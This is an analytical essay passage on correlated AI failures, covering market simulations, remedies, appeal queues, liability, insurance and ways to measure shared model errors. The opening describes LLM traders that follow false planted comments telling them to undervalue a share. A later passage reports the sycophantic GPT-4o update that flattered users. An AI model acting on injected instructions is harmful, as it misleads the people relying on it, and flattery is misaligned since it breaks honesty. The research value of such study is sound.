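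In a further experiment, every trader running on a language model received eight comments per round with the false claim that the information about the share's value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to use a lower figure. When the share was worth 120 and cost 100, it looked overpriced to these traders, and many sold. With only language models trading, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders alone. When the comments were harmless, every order moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

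This shows how badly a market can go wrong when most traders believe the same false story. It is weaker evidence about shared training, because the researchers supplied the error and told every trader to act on it. Each simulation used a single language model, so the results don't show whether a mixture of models would have been safer. A mixture might not have helped much, since traders on different models would still have read the same comments. In a real market, some people would presumably have ignored the comments and bought the cheap shares.

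### What the remedies cost

Monitoring is the least intrusive remedy. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, and that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions. She also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) calls for a measured response that might include changes to prudential regulation, the rules for keeping financial institutions sound.

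A regulator could begin with a register of which models important institutions use. But Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that systems built on different models can still share blind spots, so counting suppliers may understate the risk. Ross and colleagues want audits that measure correlation across many models directly. A regulator might give the same test cases to every benefits product on the market and see which fail together. This would cost more than a register and require access to the products, but the work would fall to the regulator, which can see all of them. A small software company can't know what its competitors' products depend on, and it would be unfair to change its risk class because of what they bought.

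Requiring variety is more intrusive. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) quotes a proposal to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. In the hiring example, such a rule could make Maria less likely to be hired. If the algorithm ranked her first 90% of the time, one of two firms sharing it would hire her in 95% of cases, compared with 88% if both had to rely on their recruiters. The figure would be highest, at 97%, if only one firm used the algorithm. But the firm without it would hire her only 33.5% of the time, instead of 47.5% if both had it, so a regulator would have to force or pay that firm to go without it.

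Another option is to combine many algorithms into one and let everyone use the result. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this for hiring, with 1,000 candidates. Firms that shared one pooled algorithm hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst. Pooling works best because every decision uses all the information. However, somebody has to pay to build the separate algorithms first, and any error that remains after pooling still affects everyone.

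Sharing information can also stop people from learning. In another of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, people choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start and everyone sees the same record, they may all abandon it for good. Groups with separate records are less likely to make the same mistake, and in the simulation they identified the better option more often.

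Some decisions could be partly random. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose work Hedden and Raghavan discuss, wants individual firms to randomise when they screen CVs. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, it rejects 90 of every 100 applicants, and each employer reads a random tenth of the rejected CVs. An applicant the tool always rejects would then have about a 65% chance that at least one employer reads their CV. Each employer would read 19 CVs per 100 applicants instead of 10. Randomising makes sense when the tool can barely tell applicants apart, but nobody should lose a benefit by lottery when they are clearly entitled to it.

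Developers could also train models so that they are less likely to all misjudge the same person. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the chance that several models all get the same case wrong. If a training method has a 20% chance of producing a model that misjudges a particular applicant, five models trained on separate data would all misjudge that applicant about 3 times in 10,000, but training them takes five times as much data as training one.

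Retraining on the same data with different random settings is cheaper, and it helps if the error came from those settings. Cohen and colleagues prove that it works well for methods whose results depend mostly on the random settings and hardly at all on the data sample. Retraining this way doesn't help if the data don't include the people concerned. Suppose good applicants with an unusual career path make up 1 in 1,000 people. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject them all. With a sample of 5,000 the chance falls to 0.7%, and getting it below one in a million takes about 14,000 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that some extra data is unavoidable in the worst case, although the amount grows slowly as the target gets stricter.

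### When everyone agrees and is right

The main reply to this view is that agreement is bad only when the shared answer is wrong. In the trading study, the same models that disrupted the market when acting on false information improved it when their information was accurate. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm than when outcomes depend on many algorithms and the order in which firms hire.

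They also reject the claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms choose. When firms share a ranking, someone who narrowly misses one job may well get the next, because the person ranked above them has taken the first. With two jobs, three candidates and random rankings, each candidate has a 1 in 3 chance of missing out whether or not the firms share a ranking.

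This is a good answer for hiring, but it depends on places being scarce. A benefits office has no fixed number of places to fill, so one person's wrongful denial doesn't create a payment for somebody else. If a shared model misreads a payslip format, the people affected may be denied every benefit they apply for. The same could be true of loans or medical diagnoses. Even in hiring, an employer that requires a minimum score might leave a post empty.

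Variety is also a strange goal when a decision has a correct answer. It would be unfair to give two people with the same earnings and circumstances different benefits just to keep their towns' errors independent. A regulator could instead let every town use the same system but require a different method to check a sample of its decisions. Gradient Institute recommends such checks by people or fixed rules as well as by models with a different training history. If a shared fault affected 5% of claimants and the second method could recognise it, checking 100 random cases would have a 99% chance of finding at least one affected claimant.

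## Does a failure become worse per person when it hits many at once?

Even if such checks find a shared fault, the people it harmed may wait a long time for help because so many need it at once. A joint failure could then hurt each person more than a separate error would. Whether it does depends on facts such as how many appeals staff an office has and whether one correction can restore everybody's payments. Catastrophe aversion, by contrast, is about values, so no measurement of harm could prove a catastrophe-averse regulator right or wrong.

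Zeckhauser (1996) writes in *The Economics of Catastrophes* that a catastrophe is no worse than any other accident for the people who die, though it is worse for those who read about it. He doubts that onlookers' distress should count for much, because we would then have to tax the whole world to make flying safer for the relatively rich people who fly.

A joint failure can still do more harm per victim, for instance if the losses aren't spread widely enough or the clean-up is wasteful. In one of Zeckhauser's examples, a loss of $1 billion causes much misery if 100,000 people lose $10,000 each, but is fairly minor if every American loses $4. The second loss hits far more people, so a large number of victims isn't bad in itself. Deaths that happen together can even cause less grief, as in Schelling's example of a family on one plane.

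### A queue of a million

Suppose the benefits office's appeals staff can clear 5,000 cases a month, and everyone wrongly denied benefits appeals immediately and goes without money until the staff reach their case. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 people appeal each month and the staff clear all their cases within the month. Together, those people wait at most 1,000 person-months (a person-month is one person waiting one month).

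If all the errors share one cause, a million people join the queue at once, and the staff need 200 months, or nearly 17 years, to clear it. Waits range from almost nothing to 200 months and average 100 months, for a total of 100 million person-months. The fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any month, so the expected total is 100,000 person-months. That is 100 times the total for separate errors, although the expected number of wrongful denials is 1,000 in both cases.

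In general, if k people join an empty queue and the staff clear c cases a month, the average wait is k/(2c) months and the total is k²/(2c). Doubling the number of people therefore doubles the average wait. This matters little while the failure is small, because up to 5,000 people can appeal at once without anyone waiting more than a month.

The wait for a correction depends on how large the failure is compared with the capacity to repair it. If an office with a million clients wrongly denied everyone and cleared 5,000 appeals a month, it would need 200 months to clear them all. An office with 1,000 clients that cleared five a month would need just as long. But a small town could perhaps borrow staff from its neighbours, while a national office has no comparable office to borrow from. To bring the average wait down to one month, the office with a million clients would have to clear 500,000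 cases a month, 100 times its normal capacity.

Automation could lengthen the queue by removing the staff who would clear it. Zeckhauser describes a similar problem with levees, which hold back ordinary floods but increase the damage when very high water breaks through. In his illustration, a levee cuts the loss in a lower flood from 20 to 0 but raises the loss in a high one from 100 to 150. One flood in three is high, so the average loss rises from about 47 to 50. An office whose software made no errors for years might see little reason to keep paying appeals staff. If it kept only enough to clear 1,000 cases a month, the average wait after a shared fault would be 500 months.

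A regulator who counts only expected harm, measured in months of waiting, already treats the shared fault as 100 times as bad as the separate errors. If the regulator then applies the power score, with its exponent of 1.2, to the person-months, the shared fault counts as 1,000 times as bad as the separate errors. This could be consistent if the regulator believes that suffering is worse when people suffer together, even after allowing for their longer waits. But if the regulator chose the exponent because large failures overwhelm the appeals staff, it has counted the longer waits twice. Evidence about backlogs supports a higher estimate of the harm, but any extra weight beyond that needs a different argument.

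### One correction for everyone

The queue is so long because the staff examine every case separately. When all the errors have one cause, the office may be able to correct the rule and restore everyone's payments without appeals. If each person then waits two months, including the time it takes to notice the fault, the expected total wait falls from 100,000 person-months to 2,000.

That is still twice the maximum for separate errors, but only if everyone with a separate error appeals. Someone who receives an isolated wrongful denial may assume it is correct and give up, and neither the office nor a journalist is likely to see a pattern in a thousand unrelated mistakes. If more than about 1 in 11 people with separate errors gave up and lost a year's benefit, those errors would cause more waiting than the shared fault.

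| What happens after the errors | Expected person-months of waiting |
|---|---|
| Separate errors, and everyone appeals | at most 1,000 |
| Separate errors, and half the victims give up and lose a year's benefit | at most 6,500 |
| Shared fault, with one correction after two months | 2,000 |
| Shared fault, with appeals and ten times the usual staff | 10,000 |
| Shared fault, with appeals and the usual staff | 100,000 |

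The method of repair changes the result for the shared fault by a factor of 50, so a regulator who knew only how many people a system reaches could not tell which kind of error would hurt each person more. Each month before the correction adds another 1,000 expected person-months, and a shared fault can be hard to notice. A million denials in one month would be hard to miss, but a fault that affected only people with an unusual payslip might look like unrelated mistakes for years.

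### From 78 minutes to four years

Four real failures show how much detection and repair can vary:

| Failure | Reach | Time before the organisation stopped it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | about 433,000 people with unlawful debts | more than four years | one decision to cancel the debts, then compensation until 2028 |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | about 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | mostly complete within ten days |
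| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | up to 500 million weekly users | about three days | return to the previous model |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | no reported injuries | unclear | pause in driverless freeway rides |

Robodebt lasted so long even though officials had early evidence of the fault. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department that later ran it compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* by the royal commission into the scheme. People began to win appeals in 2016. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that a tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate in 431 cases, but accepted averaging in the circumstances in 114 others.

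Each of those rulings dealt with one person's debt and left the averaging rule in place. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency bring significant tribunal cases to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions with wider implications. Publication would help outsiders notice a pattern. It might not have been enough here, because the government also had legal advice that it could not base debts on averaging alone, as the Federal Court of Australia noted, and carried on anyway.

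The royal commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) cites evidence of 220,439 reviews of people's payments before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. About four in five reviews therefore came after the government should have known about these problems, though some people may have had more than one review and not every review produced a debt.

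The government may have been slower to stop the scheme because it reached so many people. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through its checks on people's income, so admitting the fault would have cost far more than losing one appeal. The number of people affected also strained the department's staff. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries, as the Attorney-General's Department notes.

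When the government finally gave up, it could repair much of the financial damage with one decision. It withdrew the unlawful debts and promised to refund about A$751 million, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The rest of the harm is taking much longer to repair. Under the settlement that the Federal Court approved in June 2026, many people whose money the government had taken can accept a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence. Others may ask for an individual assessment, which can include up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric injury. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects the fixed payments to arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but the individual payments to begin only in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

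This looks like the queue in the benefits office, since somebody has to read each person's evidence of distress or illness. But if the wrongful debts had been unrelated, these people might have received no compensation, because few would have sued the government over a couple of thousand dollars. The shared cause allowed them to sue together, and about 125,000 of them are due to receive money, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Robodebt is therefore evidence for both mechanisms, but it doesn't show which had the larger effect on the average victim.

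CrowdStrike, a computer security company, noticed its fault far sooner. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows computers a file of settings for detecting attacks. The file made CrowdStrike's software try to read a 21st input when it had only 20, which crashed the computers. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. Although the file was not AI, it reached users much as an update to an AI model would.

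CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that, by Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. That was less than 1% of Windows devices, yet hospitals and airlines suffered major disruption. The harm per computer probably rose with the number that crashed in the same place. A nurse can usually move to the next computer, unless that one has crashed as well. It is therefore much worse for one hospital to lose all of its hundred computers than for a hundred hospitals to lose one each.

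Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those already stuck. Technicians first repaired these manually, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July. The number of Windows computers running its software was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the crashed ones recovered.

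CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) concluded that the company should release such files in stages and check for problems before each wider release. If the company had found the fault in a first stage that included 1% of the computers that crashed, only about 85,000 would have needed repair, and the same technicians could have reached them much sooner. Staged release therefore reduces the number of victims and may also reduce the harm to each one, so it is valuable whether or not a regulator believes that joint failures are worse per person.

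Repair was easier for OpenAI because replacing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o with the previous model corrected the chatbot for everybody, without anyone having to visit users' computers. Having many users probably also made the problem easier to detect. One user might enjoy the flattery, but complaints from many users showed within days that something had gone wrong. Harms spread over many separate chatbot conversations, however, can take much longer to trace to a common cause.

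However, OpenAI could not reverse what people had done in the meantime. If the chatbot had encouraged someone to stop taking their medication, restoring the old model would not undo the damage to their health. That harm would be just as bad if only one person had received the faulty update. So although the GPT-4o update reached a huge number of people, the harm per person may not have risen.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, stopped a problem shared by its cars before it hurt anyone. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A company can do this because it controls every car,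 whereas no authority could order all the human drivers who misread roadworks to stay off the freeway until they improved.

The pause may also have reduced safety. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. If that held on freeways, and passengers made the same journeys with human drivers instead, the pause would have led to about 100 injury crashes for every 18 it prevented. The difference on freeways could well be smaller. A good average also can't rule out a rare fault that would make thousands of cars crash on the same day, and that risk is a sensible reason to pause while engineers investigate.

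Overreaction to a joint failure can do more damage than the failure itself. Zeckhauser gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which released too little radiation to cause one expected case of cancer. The accident helped to stop the growth of American nuclear power for decades, even though electricity from coal was more dangerous. Waymo's response was much narrower, since its taxis kept running on city streets. Any extra injuries caused by an overreaction belong in the expected harm of the failure, but they are as much a reason to improve responses as to assign a stricter risk class.

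### When the money runs out

Compensation can also run out when many people need it at once. Suppose each wrongful denial costs someone $2,000 and the company that supplied the software can pay $1 billion in total. It could fully compensate 1,000 people. But a million people would lose $2 billion, so each would get back only half and end up $1,000 worse off than if the failure had affected only 1,000.

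Product liability law already treats faults in a whole product line differently from isolated ones. Franzoni's *Correlated Accidents* (2016) contrasts a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars with a mouse in a bottle of soft drink. The switch could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags, and General Motors acknowledged that the fault had caused 124 deaths. One death from the switch meant others were more likely, because thousands of cars had the same part. The mouse was an isolated accident that gave other customers no reason to worry.

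In American law, the maker of the soft drink is strictly liable and must pay even if its quality control was reasonable. For a design flaw, courts normally apply something closer to a negligence rule, so the maker does not have to pay if no safer design was available at a reasonable cost. Franzoni argues that correlation can justify this difference when people and companies dislike uncertain losses.

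Under strict liability, the company bears everyone's losses, so its risk depends on the variance of the total. For n people, that is n[1 + (n−1)r] times the variance of one person's loss, as for the errors in the benefits office. Under negligence, a company that takes enough care pays nothing and each victim bears their own loss, so the correlation makes no difference to anyone's risk. If the company would take equal care under both rules, strict liability makes the risk less costly overall only when

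A[1 + (n−1)r] < B

Here A measures how much the company dislikes risk and B measures how much the average victim does. With a million customers and a correlation of 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 10,000, so strict liability is better only if A is less than a ten-thousandth of B. A very large AI developer may meet that condition, because a loss that would ruin a household is trivial to a company worth billions. A small firm that sells benefits software is less likely to meet it. Franzoni's argument for negligence therefore seems weakest for the companies whose models reach the most people.

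Franzoni notes that safety regulation could achieve the same result as negligence, because both set a standard of care. When AI errors are strongly correlated, that gives a regulator some reason to rely on duties before release, such as testing. This reason doesn't depend on any increase in harm per person, because each victim's loss stays the same in Franzoni's model. A drawback is that someone injured by a careful company's product would receive nothing from the company.

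Insurance can pay victims when a company can't, but insurers have become wary of AI failures that would hit many clients at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording drafted by the data company Verisk.

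Insurers have reason to worry about AI errors that hit many clients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. The expected payout is $100 million a year whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the insurer will almost never pay more than $130 million in a year. If they all come from one model that fails for every client at once, the insurer will pay nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

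Each client loses $1 million in either case, so the insurer's problem is not evidence that joint failures hurt each client more. If the insurer went bankrupt, that would add harm, because its AI clients would go unpaid and people with home or car policies might too. But this harm depends on how the insurance industry shares the risk. A larger pool of insurers or a government guarantee could reduce it without making the AI any safer.

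Insurers may also refuse cover because they can't estimate the probability of a failure. Zeckhauser points out that insurers have plenty of experience with accidents that happen dozens of times a year but very little with those that happen once a century. Limiting the payout would protect the insurer but remove one of the main benefits of insurance, protection against extreme losses. When insurers exclude AI, businesses and their customers bear more of the loss, so a failure that hits many of them at once may be worse for each one.

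Solvency is also a poor guide to how serious uninsured harms are. Robodebt's refunds and two settlements come to at most about A$1.4 billion, which a national government can easily afford. The scheme did not threaten any insurer with bankruptcy, but the court heard of many documented deaths connected with its debts.

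## Can correlation between AI errors be measured?

An insurer that wants to price a shared AI fault, or a regulator that wants to put it in a stricter class, needs a rough estimate of how strongly errors are correlated. The benefits office examples used an assumed figure, such as 0.01 between any two clients. Researchers have mostly measured a different correlation, between two AI models that answer the same question. This is the relevant correlation when 1,000 towns buy software built on different models, and it is fairly easy to study because developers already run hundreds of models on the same tests.

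### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. One source was Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. If each model had picked at random from the three wrong options, the two would have chosen the same one a third of the time. On average, pairs did so 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, chance agreement was 12.7% and actual agreement 42.3%.

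Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for these connections. Their regression for HELM implies 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, but 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. The trading study by Ross and colleagues later found a similar pattern among seven models.

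A list of suppliers might reveal little about which models make the same errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

The researchers also had 20 models score 60 résumés, and simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. But all the firms were filling the same job, so every firm should reject a poor résumé for that job. The simulation therefore doesn't separate shared errors from correct rejections.

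A similar doubt applies to the 60% figure, because the chance rate is one third only if all wrong answers are equally tempting. Suppose one wrong option on every question attracts three-quarters of the models that err, and the other two split the rest. Two models that erred independently would then choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences between wrong answers or between easy and hard questions.

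### Agreement beyond chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also counts agreement on right answers. It builds on an older measure called error consistency. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of questions equal to

E = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)

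Two models that are each 90% accurate should therefore agree on 82% of questions by chance. If O is the share on which they actually agree, error consistency is

(O − E) / (1 − E)

This is 0 when the models agree exactly as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

Goel and colleagues changed error consistency in two ways. They count two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas error consistency counts them as agreement. They also use the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% is almost identical to one that gives them 51% and 49%, but comparing only their top choices would show complete disagreement.

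The study applied this measure to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. These models are well behind current ones, so the result is better evidence of a trend than of how similar today's best models are.

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and follow the majority, which helps much less if the programs tend to fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed in a million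 tests. If the programs had failed independently and every test had been equally difficult, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder than others and lead different programmers to make the same mistakes.

### Easy questions and hard ones

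Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that uneven difficulty may also explain much of the agreement between AI models. Their challenge comes from within the field, since Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan worked on the original model of algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose a test is half easy questions and half hard ones. Two models each correctly answer 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones, so both are 70% accurate overall. Within each half, their errors are independent.

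| Questions | Both right | Both wrong | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% |
| Hard | 20.25% | 30.25% | 50.5% |
| Whole test | 55.25% | 15.25% | 70.5% |
| Prediction from 70% accuracy alone | 49% | 9% | 58% |

The models agree on 70.5% of questions, while their accuracy alone predicts 58%, so their error consistency is 0.30. An analyst who didn't know that the questions had two levels of difficulty would conclude that the models had something in common. Goel and colleagues' measure has the same weakness. With ten options per question and wrong answers picked at random, it would be about 0.14 for these models, but it should be zero if uneven difficulty doesn't count as similarity.

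Jo and colleagues call the assumption about how often independent systems would agree a null model. A null model based only on accuracy treats every question alike. To add difficulty, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the chance that model j answers question i correctly as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

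Jo and colleagues then subtracted this probability from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model had a 45% chance of being right, the remainder is 0.55 when it got the question right and −0.45 when it got it wrong. They then calculated how strongly the remainders of each pair of models were correlated. For the two invented models above, the correlation would be zero.

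They tested this on HELM and on a larger set of Hugging Face models. Most pairs looked strongly correlated when the null model left out difficulty, but the correlations shrank substantially when it was included, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Because they gave each answer option its own difficulty, the method also attributed to difficulty some agreement on tempting wrong answers that Kim and colleagues had counted as correlated error.

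Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty didn't explain why stronger models make more similar mistakes. Both findings could be right, because difficulty might account for much of the agreement between models in general without explaining why that agreement rises with accuracy.

### A blind spot that looks like a hard question

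Nobody knows in advance how hard each question is for a language model, so Jo and colleagues had to estimate it from the models' own answers. This can make a shared fault look like a hard question. For example, five benefits products might all misread a new payslip format because they rely on the same model. An analyst who sees only those five may conclude that the payslips are hard to read. If five unrelated products read the same payslips without trouble, the analyst can tell that the first five share a fault.

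Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 small models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of them were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so one would expect them to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed only the forests, the correlation between them almost vanished. It appeared as they added other kinds of model and then 25 artificial ones that made random errors. On HELM, OpenAI's models likewise looked unrelated when analysed alone, but correlated once the comparison included other companies' models.

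A theorem in the paper explains why variety helps. When models or questions are too alike, very different estimates of ability and difficulty fit the results almost equally well. The theorem limits how much these estimates can differ. The limit is proportional to 1/√h, where h measures variety, so it doubles when variety falls to a quarter.

Their first theorem shows that a flexible enough null model can explain away any correlation. With two models, an analyst could sort the questions into four groups by whether both models, only the first, only the second, or neither answered correctly. Within each group, each model's chance of success is 0 or 1, so one model's result adds no information about the other's. The errors are therefore independent within every group, even if the models are identical copies. The same method works for any number of models, although 20 models could need about a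 million groups.

Such a null model is useless because it only relabels the results. But its existence means that no results can prove excess correlation until someone decides what the null model is allowed to explain. Jo and colleagues recommend making this choice on theoretical grounds, trying several reasonable null models, and looking for the reason if the answers differ.

Jo and colleagues followed their own advice and allowed models to have two kinds of ability instead of one. The Hugging Face models then fell into two clusters, which matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths. They concluded that these models share some errors because of their origins. On HELM, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect what they shared.

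### When the reason matters

Someone who loses benefits because every available system misread their payslip is no better off if the payslip was hard to read. Knight and Leveson argued similarly that all that matters in operation is that their programs fail together. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong 15.25% of the time, rather than the 9% expected if their errors were independent. A regulator who wants to know how many people two systems would both fail doesn't need a null model and can count the test cases that both get wrong, provided that those cases resemble real ones.

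The null model matters when the regulator has to choose a remedy. If the systems make the same errors because the payslips are smudged, buying from another supplier won't help much, but asking claimants for a second document might. If the cause is a shared flaw in their training, a system from another supplier or a human check could catch the errors.

Comparing AI with people is one way to tell these causes apart. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an ecosystem-level audit, which looks at all the systems a person might encounter instead of one at a time. Part of the audit compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models were all correct or all wrong more often than if their errors were independent on images of darker skin, and slightly less often on images of lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference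 between skin tones.

If images of darker skin were just harder to judge, the doctors should probably have shown a similar pattern. But two doctors are a very small sample, and people may find different images hard. The audit also covered nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, with 1.7 million pieces of data. In every setting, the systems succeeded or failed together more often than the baseline predicted. When one system improved, the gains went mostly to people whom other systems already served well, so the number of people whom every system failed dropped by less than expected from the improvement in accuracy.

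Forecasts need extra care, because the definition of an error can itself create a correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities that three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave for 568 events. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so the three models' errors for each event include the same outcome. The errors' average correlation was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models behave almost like a single forecaster.

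But a high correlation on this definition is weak evidence that forecasters think alike. Suppose two people who know nothing make unrelated guesses about many events, half of which happen. If their guesses average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the correlation between their errors will be 0.86, because both guesses are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Comparing the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters and found no clear effect, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

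### Ten applications, ten rejections

Exam questions and forecasts are very different from the decisions that AI law is meant to govern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about real decisions. It uses records from a single vendor, pymetrics, covering 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

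Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as their attitude to risk. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, then used the model to choose which applicants to recommend. On average, it didn't recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to consider those people further.

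Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, got no recommendation. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the figure would be about 0.016%, or fewer than one person. The evidence from people who applied to four positions is stronger because there were nearly 36,000 of them. In that group, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if every rejection were independent.

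The researchers' own baseline is more careful because it allows for some positions being more selective than others. For the positions one person applied to, they calculate how often randomly chosen applicants, one for each position, would all fail. Actual applicants failed at every position more often than this, however many they applied to.

This is partly because 42 of the models served more than one employer, although very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies. The reuse of game results probably matters more. Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days, so different models often assessed the same performance. If someone played badly because they were ill, that result could affect every application they made for most of a year. The models' errors would then be correlated even if the models had little else in common.

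Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which the economist Patrick Kline and others sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. They treated applications with the same name and other characteristics as coming from one person. Of the 124 invented people with ten applications, 6.4% would be expected to hear from no employer if the companies decided independently, and 3.2% heard from none. The results were consistent with independence regardless of how many applications each person had.

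The share who failed everywhere was therefore about the same in both datasets, 3.2% and 4%. The share expected by chance differed, since Kline's companies ignored about three-quarters of applications. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. But Kline's team designed its résumés to be equally appealing, so the experiment had no weak candidates whom every employer would reject for good reason. This means it can't show what separate employers would do with real applicants.

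The researchers also had the same applicants assessed for jobs they had never applied for, which is impossible with human recruiters. In a random sample of applicants, 939 received decisions from 495 models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations, though someone with that record would still have about a 1 in 3 chance of being rejected by all ten models if ten were chosen at random.

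Nobody applies for every job, so Bommasani and colleagues also ran a more realistic version that limited each person to models sharing at least one applicant with the models that had assessed that person. People needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

### Weak applicants or shared mistakes?

These results show that the models' decisions were correlated, but correct decisions can be correlated too. Suppose 5% of applicants face a 95% chance of rejection from every employer, and the other 95% face a 39% chance. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%. Suppose also that each employer decides independently, with no shared vendor or model. About 3% of applicants would then be rejected on all ten applications, and almost all of them would be from the smaller group.

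That example gives too few failures among people with four applications, but a slightly different one fits both figures:

| Chance of rejection | Fail all four | Fail all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 41.8% for everyone | 3.1% | 0.016% |
| 95% for 5% of applicants, 39% for the rest | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| 87.5% for 15% of applicants, about 34% for the rest | 9.9% | 3.9% |
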